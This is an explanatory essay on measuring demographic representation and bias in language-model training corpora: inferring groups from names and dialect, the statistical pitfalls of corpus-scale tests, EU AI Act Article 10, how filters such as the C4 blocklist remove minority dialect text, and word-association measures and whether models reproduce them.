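The closest equivalent of an applicant's group is the author's group, but web pages rarely state it. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) partly solved this in *AboutMe* by using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and paired each description with another page from the same site. They trained a model to pick out the roles people claimed, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". On test sentences, it scored 0.898 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed roles and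 false ones.

Three-quarters of the websites belonged to organisations, so much of the web has no individual author whose sex or race an auditor could record. Sites without a self-description are missing from the data. Lucy and colleagues did not try to identify race or gender, because people seldom state them on these pages and guesses could be wrong.

When a text has a byline, auditors often infer sex or ethnicity from the name. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) checked such inferences against the self-reports of 19,924 social science authors. The most popular tool got gender wrong for 4.6% of them. Its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men, and among Chinese authors it was wrong for 43% of women and 13% of men. It misclassified every non-binary author because it has no non-binary category.

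More data would not remove these errors, since some names do not identify a gender. "Andrea" is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. If 77% of people named Leslie are women, labelling every Leslie a woman is wrong 23% of the time. To estimate totals, Lockhart and colleagues recommend counting each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman, much as auditors of lending do when they estimate applicants' race from surnames. This works only if the share of Leslies who are women is about the same in the corpus as in the reference data.

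Names that a tool cannot classify cause a different problem, because they are more common in some groups than in others. *Inferring gender from first names* examines a database of cancer-trial authors in which 18.1% had no established gender. Of these, 43.8% had hyphenated Asian names, compared with 3.8% of the others. Leaving out unclassified authors, as hiring auditors leave out applicants who decline to state their race, would remove many Asian authors from the results.

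Auditors count pronouns, names and identity terms such as "Muslim" or "lesbian" to find out whom a text is about. The counts are exact, but the words can be ambiguous. "Black" may describe a car, and a "she" in an article about a man may be his lawyer. Writers also tend to mention a person's group when they think it is unusual. "Female surgeon" is a more common phrase than "male surgeon", though most surgeons have been men, so a count of identity terms partly measures what writers found worth mentioning.

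Identifying dialect in text requires a classifier, and the one used by Deas and colleagues was trained on Twitter posts. Three native speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had assigned a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators thought 51% of the texts that contained features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker; some were corporate social media posts imitating it. The true share of African American Language in C4 could be even lower than the published figure, though nobody knows how many documents the classifier missed.

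Location is easier to measure, but it is only loosely related to the people involved. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early study of C4, located pages by their servers' IP addresses. According to Princeton University lecture slides on the study, 51.3% of 175,000 sampled pages were in the United States, 3.4% in India and 0.03% in Nigeria, although India and Nigeria have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations. These figures overstate the gap by an unknown amount because many sites rent servers abroad.

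Country suffixes such as ".uk" avoid that problem but cover only 10.38% of the sites in Lucy and colleagues' collection. They could assign a country to 63.2% of the sites by searching the self-descriptions for place names. A manual check of 200 pages suggested that 91% of the assignments were right. Some of the errors involved companies that mention the countries they ship to more often than their own.

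Mistaken labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the auditor of the million biographical sentences used a tool to assign sex by name, and the tool made the same errors that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese authors, putting 43% of the women's sentences with the men's and 13% of the men's with the women's. If the errors were unrelated to leadership words, the measured rates would be 2.3% and 2.8%. Mislabeling alone would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.83.

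### A million sentences are not a million observations

The z-test is less useful in a corpus, where the counts are rarely small. Suppose the leadership words occurred in 2.9% of the sentences about women and 3.0% of those about men. The ratio would be 0.97, a gap few readers would notice, but z would be about 2.7, which is significant. With a hundred million sentences in the same proportions, z would be 27. Because z grows with the square root of the sample size, nearly every difference is significant in a large enough corpus, however trivial.

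It is not obvious what "chance" means when an auditor applies the test to a corpus. Someone who has counted every sentence already knows the rates, apart from labelling errors. The test is useful only for drawing conclusions about something larger, such as the text that another crawl of the web would collect.

When applied to text, the z-test wrongly treats each sentence as independent evidence. Sentences from one website share authors, subjects and templates, and many are copies. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates and that a single preprint server supplied more than 12% of the corpus. No site supplies as much as 0.05% of C4, but one line of blog boilerplate appears in it more than 750,000 times.

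A single site can produce most of a gap, even when z is large. In the original example, the rates are 2% and 3%, and z is about 28. Suppose a business directory supplied 10,000 of the sentences about men, and 6,000 of those contain leadership words. Without the directory, the men's rate falls to 15,000 in 690,000, or 2.2%, and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92.

Resampling by source reveals this kind of dependence. The auditor draws websites at random from the full list, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many sites as the original, and includes all the sentences from each site drawn. The auditor then computes the ratio, repeats the procedure about a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

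The directory will be absent from about 37% of these samples, appear once in another 37%, and appear at least twice in the rest. The ratio will be about 0.92 without it, 0.67 when it appears once and 0.53 when it appears twice. Even if nothing else varied, the range would run from roughly 0.44 to 0.92. Resampling individual sentences would give a range of 0.65 to 0.69, which is far too narrow. Resampling by source is unreliable when a corpus has only a few large sources, and the auditor has to remove text copied between sites first.

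Real corpora can be just as uneven. Deas and colleagues examined 176 million documents in randomly chosen blocks from RedPajama-v2, a larger successor to RedPajama. They estimated the share of African American Language at 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. If the documents had been sampled independently, the margin would have been about 0.001 percentage points, so the blocks must have differed greatly. The estimate is also doubtful because the number of documents they report as flagged is 0.39% of the sample.

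### Why 0.8 means nothing in a corpus

No regulator has extended the four-fifths rule to text. A low ratio in hiring means that people may have lost a chance at a job, which is not true of a low ratio for leadership words in text.

The ratio is also easy to change. An auditor could instead count the sentences without leadership words, which make up 98% of those about women and 97% of those about men. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger then gives 0.99. Employers cannot improve a poor impact ratio by using rejection rates, because the guidelines specify selection rates, but no such rule exists for text. The choice of words matters as much. If the auditor added more common words to the list until it matched 39% of the sentences about women and 40% of those about men, the gap would still be one percentage point, but the ratio would be 0.98. Reporting both rates, the word list and the range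 from resampling gives a reader more information than a pass or a fail.

### What European law asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal test of representation in training data. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official online text with this year's amendments, requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

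The article partly settles the choice of baseline. It requires data to have "the appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used, and to reflect the setting where the system will operate. For a program that screens nurses in Spain, the natural comparison is people who apply for nursing jobs in Spain, even if their sex ratio differs from that of the country's population or old personnel files.

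Article 10 of the EU AI Act gives no minimum share or ratio. Legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* (2025) scored descriptions of AI systems for compliance, and one declined to give a weak system the lowest mark because the article has "few brightline requirements". "Representative" also may not mean equal shares. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a study of data bias under the Act, says the term usually refers to a dataset's ability to support an accurate model for a target population. By that definition, a 30% share could be plenty for one task and too little for another, and the only way to find out is to test the model.

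Article 10 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them days before. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

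The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. A later standard on data could still supply the numbers that the law leaves out.

The amending regulation also moved and widened a permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that deploy those systems and developers of other AI systems and models, but it does not oblige the added groups to look for bias. They may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not do. They must protect it, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Guessing an author's ethnicity from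 a name probably counts as handling sensitive data, so the permission matters for audits of text as well as audits of applicants.

Recruitment tools built on general-purpose language models raise a harder problem, because the company selling the tool has usually never seen the corpus behind the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to recital 67 of the Act's preamble, which extends the requirements on representativeness and errors to the labels in a dataset. Most web text, however, has no group labels to check. The Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and access the tool's maker needs to comply. The supplier can describe which websites it used and how it filtered them, but it generally does not know who wrote the text either.

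## Filters that decide which text is kept

A supplier that cannot identify who wrote its training text can still count the documents its filters removed. Because a filter either keeps or removes each document, an auditor can calculate the share of a group's documents that it keeps, called the retention rate, and compare groups just as they would compare selection rates.

Filters removed about two-thirds of the English pages collected for C4, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. The corpus began with 1.1 billion pages from one month of Common Crawl and ended with 365 million.

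### Retention at each stage

A typical pipeline has four stages. A language identifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English and drops pages below a cut-off. A blocklist removes every page that contains a forbidden word. A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, and keeps the pages with high scores. Deduplication removes repeated copies.

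Suppose a crawl contains 100,000 documents in mainstream English and 10,000 in a minority dialect.

| Stage | Mainstream left | Dialect left | Retention ratio at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 96,000 (96% kept) | 9,000 (90% kept) | 0.94 |
| Blocklist | 90,240 (94%) | 7,200 (80%) | 0.85 |
| Quality classifier | 36,096 (40%) | 2,448 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Deduplication | 25,267 (70%) | 1,958 (80%) | 0.88, for mainstream |
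| Whole pipeline | 25.3% kept | 19.6% kept | 0.78 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline as a whole fails it. The ratios for the first three stages multiply to 0.68, and deduplication raises the result to 0.78 because the mainstream pages in this example include more copies. Removing a duplicate page still leaves its text in another copy, so an auditor interested in content should count distinct texts from the start.

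In the Connecticut promotion case, a balanced final result did not excuse an unequal exam, because each candidate had a personal claim to fair treatment at that stage. Documents have no such claim, and the final ratio matters more for what a model learns than the ratio at each stage, which mainly helps to find the filter responsible for an imbalance. The final ratio cannot be calculated from most published studies because they test filters one at a time on raw text, as Lucy and colleagues acknowledge of their own study.

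### Counting removals instead

The blocklist and the quality classifier in the table have the same retention ratio, 0.85, but the blocklist removes 20% of dialect documents and 6% of mainstream ones, more than a threefold difference. The quality classifier removes them at nearly equal rates, 66% and 60%. The retention ratio does not show large differences in removal when a filter keeps almost everything, a problem approval ratios also have for loans, and removal rates do not show large differences in retention when a filter removes almost everything.

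The retention ratio describes how a filter changes the balance of dialect and mainstream text in the corpus. If a crawl has one dialect document for every ten mainstream ones, a filter with a ratio of 0.85 leaves 0.85 dialect documents for every ten mainstream ones. The removal rates are more useful for judging whether a filter singles out a dialect. An auditor should report both the ratio and the removal rates.

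In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) give real figures for this comparison. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web pages, matched the names in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and ran seven filters. Three of the filters show how much the measures can differ for mentions of Western men and women.

| Filter | Men removed | Women removed | Retention ratio |
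|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.99, for women |
| The blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.98, for women |
| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 0.83, for men |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text make women's underrepresentation worse. That is true of those filters, but a developer who applied the blocklist and then this quality classifier would keep about 54% of the mentions of men and 64% of those of women, if the two filters acted independently. The quality classifier affects who ends up in the corpus far more than the blocklist does. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality classifiers aside because those classifiers are poor at removing harmful text, which makes sense in a study of harm reduction.

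The harm filters' gap also arose partly because the filters removed some text that their developers wanted to remove. Among Western women in the removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

### The C4 blocklist

C4's blocklist began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. It includes "sex", "porn" and several slurs, and a single occurrence of any listed word removes the whole page. This filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

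Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on Twitter data to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. Deas's team later applied the same classifier to other corpora.

| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.72 |
| African American | 42% | 0.62 |

The last two fail the four-fifths rule, and their removal rates are five and seven times that of White-aligned English. Counts published by Deas and colleagues agree fairly well with these rates. Of 447,032 documents in African American Language, 280,604 (63%) remained after the blocklist was applied, compared with 92% of all documents.

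These figures may exaggerate the gap, because the classifier and the blocklist can depend on the same words. A reclaimed slur common in Black users' tweets makes a page more likely to be classified as African American Language and guarantees its removal. But when native speakers read a sample for Deas and colleagues, they found features of the dialect more often in the removed texts than in the surviving ones, so the classifier's labels alone don't explain the gap.

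Documents that a filter removes are easy to assess afterwards. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation had the strongest link to removal. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also discarded many discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage. The researchers recommended against using blocklists at all.

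### Whose writing counts as quality

OpenAI built the quality filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and researchers can use a school's address to match its articles with census data.

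For 968 of the schools, the researchers estimated how the average score, a probability between 0 and 100%, varied with the area. The estimated score was 6.9 percentage points lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one. It was 5.9 points higher in an area where all adults had degrees than in one where none did, and it rose by 1.0 point with each doubling of home values.

Take one school in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $125,000. Another is in a fully urban county, where 60% have degrees and the median home costs $500,000. The predicted gap is

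0.8 × 6.9 + 0.4 × 5.9 + 2 × 1.0 ≈ 9.9 percentage points.

The gap is modest, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The school comparison did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap may arise because students in different places write about different things.

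The filter's scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Scores on 12,100 English-proficiency essays correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning works, nonfiction and novels scored higher than poetry and plays.

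Gururangan and colleagues measured scores, so their results do not give a retention ratio. Lucy and colleagues came closer to one by simulating two cut-offs on their 10.3 million websites, one that kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and one that removed the bottom 10%. With a copy of the same GPT-3 filter, the first cut-off kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites, and the second removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites. Pages by individuals were kept more often than pages by organisations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

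Language identifiers made a different kind of error, labeling some English pages as non-English. CLD2, one such tool, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. If it removed 5% of the European pages, it would remove 12% of the Asian ones, so it would keep Asian pages at 0.93 times the European rate. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained foreign names that the software misclassified as foreign text. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

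### African American Language in twelve corpora

In the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, the share of African American Language ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered corpus that they treated as a separate point of comparison.

FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages in a larger corpus, FineWeb, that a classifier rated as educational. African American Language made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, and its share in FineWeb-Edu was roughly a thirtieth of that. Its retention ratio, meaning its retention rate divided by that of the whole corpus, was therefore about 0.03, by far the lowest in this literature. A large caveat is that an educational filter should remove the many lists of search terms that the dialect classifier mistakes for the dialect.

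The team's native speakers doubted the authenticity of about half the dialect texts they found in C4, and 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. About 12% of the C4 documents flagged as African American Language shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with published hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

The readers also judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts remaining in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. Both rates were higher before the blocklist was applied, so it did some of what its makers intended. The stereotype figure is unreliable because the readers' agreement on it was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed fairly well on who sounded like a native speaker (0.62).

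Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They compared the average scores of 235,490 texts in African American Language from RedPajama-v2 with those of an equal number in mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters favoured mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia as the example of high-quality text, which is surprising given its formal prose.

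The result is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the classifier did worst in that range, and the team's readers found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of those texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed dialect texts were not in the dialect, and the filters may have been marking down keyword lists. A second experiment used real conversations, tweets and lyrics. Eleven of the filters scored the conversations highest, but the experiment included no mainstream conversations for comparison, so it could not show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself.

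### Filters in current use

Developers now rely heavily on classifiers trained to reproduce a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a large model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict those ratings with less compute. The training recipe in *IMU-1* (2026) applies this classifier to web text with a cut-off of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. If two groups of text have different average scores, the ratio between their retention rates can therefore differ from one stage to the next.

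One classifier can also filter several corpora. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, notes that the same educational classifier produced subsets of two large web corpora, FineWeb and DCLM. A page that scores poorly is left out of both subsets.

There is little direct evidence about whom these newer filters exclude. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that filtering still removes minority dialects, but it relies largely on studies from 2024 and earlier. The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers two word lists and two older classifiers. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

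These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a filter removes a sentence about a given group. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the four filters flag 100 about the first group and 1,000 about the second. If the blocklist flags 77 of those 100 and 480 of those 1,000, its rate among flagged sentences is higher for the first group (77% against 48%), but its rate among all sentences is much lower (0.8% against 4.8%). The study shows which filter catches which mentions but doesn't establish the retention ratio.

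Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text could be lower.

### What a removed document loses

Dodge and colleagues call the exclusion of minority text an allocational harm, the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity. It is hard to say who has lost what. Writers whose pages are removed still have those pages, and, as Lucy and colleagues point out, some would rather stay out of training data because of copyright or lack of consent. The people harmed are more likely to be future users, whom a model trained without their dialect may understand less well. Dodge and colleagues predict this, but confirming it requires testing the model, because a retention rate only measures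 how much text the filter keeps.

People also disagree about which text a corpus should contain. The two students recommended removing 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and keeping 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both sets included advertisements for sexual services. Speakers of a dialect may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

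A better retention ratio can make the corpus worse. Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 genuine examples of a dialect and 5,000 caricatures of it, and a developer is choosing between two filters that each keep 65% of mainstream text.

| | Genuine kept | Caricatures kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| Filter B | 2,000 | 4,500 | 1.0 |

Filter B easily passes the four-fifths rule, but it keeps fewer genuine dialect texts and far more caricatures of the dialect. The retention ratio means little for dialect until native speakers have read a sample of what each filter keeps and removes.

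### Valid reasons and less skewed alternatives

Developers can test whether a filter improves a model for its intended use by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing them. Evidence that it does is the nearest equivalent of showing that a hiring test is job-related.

Quality filters do not always improve a model, so a developer cannot justify one by its name alone. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an educational filter for Arabic kept 137 billion words and a looser filter kept 171 billion, but the model trained on the smaller set was more accurate on ten benchmarks. For German, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a filter based on FineWeb-Edu's ratings did no better than leaving the text unfiltered, while a filter that used different examples of good text did help.

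Narrower criteria are easier to defend and to challenge. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found "text quality" too ambiguous for a language model to rate consistently, and trained separate classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content.

However, benchmark scores are a biased measure of a filter's quality. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter can remove all of it without lowering the score. Some filters are even trained on benchmark questions. The examples of good text in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) include a multilingual version of MMLU, a standard exam-style test. Preferring exam-like text may be reasonable if the model will tutor students, but it is a poor way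 to filter if the model will summarise what patients tell their doctors.

The last step in a disparate-impact case is the search for an equally effective alternative. This is easier with documents than with people because a developer can run the same pages through many filters. C4's language identifier required 99% confidence that a page was in English, while other corpora have used 50%. Checking paragraphs instead of whole pages would keep the English parts of bilingual sites. A toxicity classifier could replace the blocklist, and it removed far fewer mentions of women in the figures from Stranisci and Hardmeier. But the two filters catch different text, so a fair comparison would set both to remove the same amount of harmful material and then compare which groups are affected by what else they remove.

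Better filters can only keep what the crawl contains. Dropping C4's blocklist would raise the share of African American Language from about 0.08% of documents to 0.11%. Most of the tested filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation above lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

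## Associations in training text and whether models repeat them

Better filters and sources change how much text a corpus contains about each group, but they don't change the associations in that text, meaning the words or judgements that tend to appear with the group's names or labels. Auditors measure an association by counting how often a name or label appears with a given word or judgement, then comparing that count with the one expected if the two were unrelated.

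### Counting words near a group's name

The simplest measure is the co-occurrence rate, the share of sentences about a group that contain a given word. In the earlier example of a million biographical sentences, leadership words occurred in 2% of the 300,000 sentences about women and 3% of the 700,000 about men.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance:

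PMI(word, group) = log₂ [ P(word and group) / (P(word) × P(group)) ]

Leadership words appear in 2.7% of sentences, and 30% of sentences are about women. If the two were unrelated, 0.81% of sentences would be about women and contain leadership words, but only 0.6% are. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore log₂(0.6/0.81), or −0.43. For men it is +0.15. Zero means no association, and each additional point means the overlap is twice as large relative to chance. The difference between the two scores is log₂(3%/2%), where 3% and 2% are the rates of leadership words in sentences about men and women. For comparing two groups on one word, PMI therefore adds no information beyond those rates. It is more useful for ranking thousands of words by how closely they are associated with one group.

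Rare words distort a ranking by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose 30% of the sentences in a corpus are about women, and "beekeeper" occurs in three sentences, all about women. Its PMI with women is log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74, the highest score any word can have. But three sentences picked at random would all be about women 2.7% of the time, and a large corpus contains thousands of words this rare, so many of them will get the highest score by chance.

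Log-odds with a prior corrects for this. Political scientists devised the method to find the words that distinguish one party's speeches from the other's. The auditor adds some imaginary sentences to each group, in which every word occurs at its overall rate in the corpus. If y of a group's n sentences contain the word, and α of the α₀ imaginary ones do, the group's odds are

odds = (y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α).

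The score is the difference between the two groups' log-odds, divided by its approximate standard error:

z = (ln odds_women − ln odds_men) / √( 1/(y_women + α) + 1/(y_men + α) ).

With 10,000 imaginary sentences for each group, the two methods rank the same words differently.

| Word | Sentences about women | Sentences about men | PMI with women | Log-odds z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "married" | 30,000 | 42,000 | 0.47 | 72 |
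| "beekeeper" | 3 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.9 |
| Leadership words | 6,000 | 21,000 | −0.43 | −28 |

PMI ranks "beekeeper" first, while under log-odds "married" ranks first and "beekeeper" is indistinguishable from noise. The log-odds z-scores are better for ranking words than for testing significance, because sentences in a corpus are not independent.

Counts can miss indirect associations. "Engineer" may seldom share a sentence with "he" and still appear in the same kinds of sentences. The word-embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017, can detect this. The auditor trains a small model that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how alike two embeddings are. Each word of interest then gets a score:

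s(word) = average similarity to a list of male words − average similarity to a list of female words.

Suppose the scores are 0.10 for "engineer", 0.14 for "mechanic", −0.12 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "teacher". The first pair averages 0.12 and the second −0.08. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.12, gives an effect size of about 1.65, close to the maximum of 2. To test significance, the auditor regroups the words in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. A real test needs longer lists, because four words can form two pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six.

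The result depends on the word lists and on how the auditor trained the embeddings. It is also hard to trace to particular documents, whereas an auditor can look up the sentences that contributed to a count.

### From word counts to regard

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether text in Common Crawl describes the people it mentions favorably or unfavorably, which none of the measures above shows.

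The researchers began with 97 keywords in ten classes, such as religion, disability and nationality. Some keywords are ambiguous ("Asian" may describe visitors or cuisine), so they wrote a short definition for each, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity", and took 1,000 sentences per keyword from Common Crawl. They used a large language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to label whether the keyword fitted its definition in each sentence, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels.

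Agreement between the small model and Mixtral was moderate (kappa of about 0.59). In a manual check of a few keywords, people agreed with one another and with the models at similar levels (0.56 to 0.70), so some of these cases are hard for both people and models.

The researchers next classified regard, meaning how favourably a sentence presents the person. They used another Mixtral model to label 50,000 sentences per keyword as positive, neutral or negative, then trained a second small model on the labels. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.91 with one averaging method and 0.82 with another that gives rare categories more weight. But the test labels also came from Mixtral models, so these scores measure how well the classifier agrees with Mixtral, not with people. If Mixtral labelled sentences about one religion too negatively, the classifier could learn to do the same and still score well.

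Udagawa and colleagues applied both models to sentences from more than 3 million English documents, using up to 100,000 sentences per keyword. They gave each word two scores. The frequency score is the word's rate in sentences about one group divided by its average rate across comparable groups. Among sentences that contain both the word and the group, the regard score is the share with a given label divided by the average share of the three labels, which is always one third. The combined score is the smaller of the two.

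Suppose a word is four times as common in sentences about Arabs as in those about the average group, and 70% of the sentences where it appears with "Arab" are negative. The frequency score is 4, the regard score for negative sentences is 2.1, and the combined score is 2.1. If only 10% were negative, the combined score would be 0.3, and the word would fall far down the negative list.

When ranked by frequency alone, the words most associated with "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". The combined score produced a positive list that included "generosity" and "hospitality" and a negative list that included "terrorist" and "bomb". The researchers compared the rankings for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes. The 500 highest-ranked words included 47% of SeeGULL's negative stereotypes under the combined score and 25% under frequency alone.

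Among the racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at just over 20%. Words such as "supremacist" and "racists" were prominent in these sentences.

Udagawa and colleagues tried to reduce such associations by removing negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The rate of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19% of its former level, and the rate of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46%. "Generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common in sentences about Arabs.

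Reducing a 20% share to 1% is a drastic edit because it means deleting about 96% of the negative sentences, including accurate news reports. One sentence that the paper says could be deleted describes three white men making racist comments while assaulting someone. The researchers did not train a language model on the edited text, so they showed that the edit changed the corpus but not that it would change a model.

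### What the measures miss

The sentence "Not every white person is racist" raises the co-occurrence count for "white" and "racist" just as an accusation would. Co-occurrence rates, PMI and log-odds don't account for the "not", and the embedding test largely doesn't either, because the embeddings are learned from the same neighbouring words. The regard classifier labelled this sentence neutral, so it can handle some negation.

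Quotations are harder to label because the correct label depends on the purpose of the audit. A newspaper may disapprove of a politician's insult about Mexicans when it quotes it, but the insult is still in the text the model is trained on. Irony can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing any of the words an auditor would count. Udagawa and colleagues did not report the classifier's accuracy on quotations or irony.

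Text that condemns the mistreatment of a group can also look like hostility towards it. The negative list for "Black" includes "fatally", "cops", "shot", "breathe" and "falsely". Many of these sentences are probably about police killings, and a report that officers shot an unarmed man does not express a low opinion of him. An essay that attacks a stereotype may also repeat it a dozen times. An auditor can catch such errors by reading a sample of the sentences that produced each high score.

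Counts for small groups are unstable under every method. If a corpus has 200 sentences about a small ethnic group and two mention crime, one more article with two such sentences would nearly double the rate. A prior reduces the effect of small counts, but it cannot show what a larger, more varied set of texts would have contained.

### Evidence that models follow their corpora

Testing whether models repeat these associations requires models whose training data is public. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two such families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and two standard collections of sentence pairs. In one pair, one sentence says that Italy is known for being full of "lazy" people, and the other says "diligent" people. For each pair, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the associated words, in this case "Italy" with each adjective,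 by counting how often they appeared within 40 words of each other in the training data. They then checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

An untrained model showed no relationship between its preference for stereotyped sentences and the corpus's. From the 2,000th training step onward, models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly where the corpus favoured it, even after the researchers adjusted for sentence length and how common the words were. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes developed in the first 7% of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

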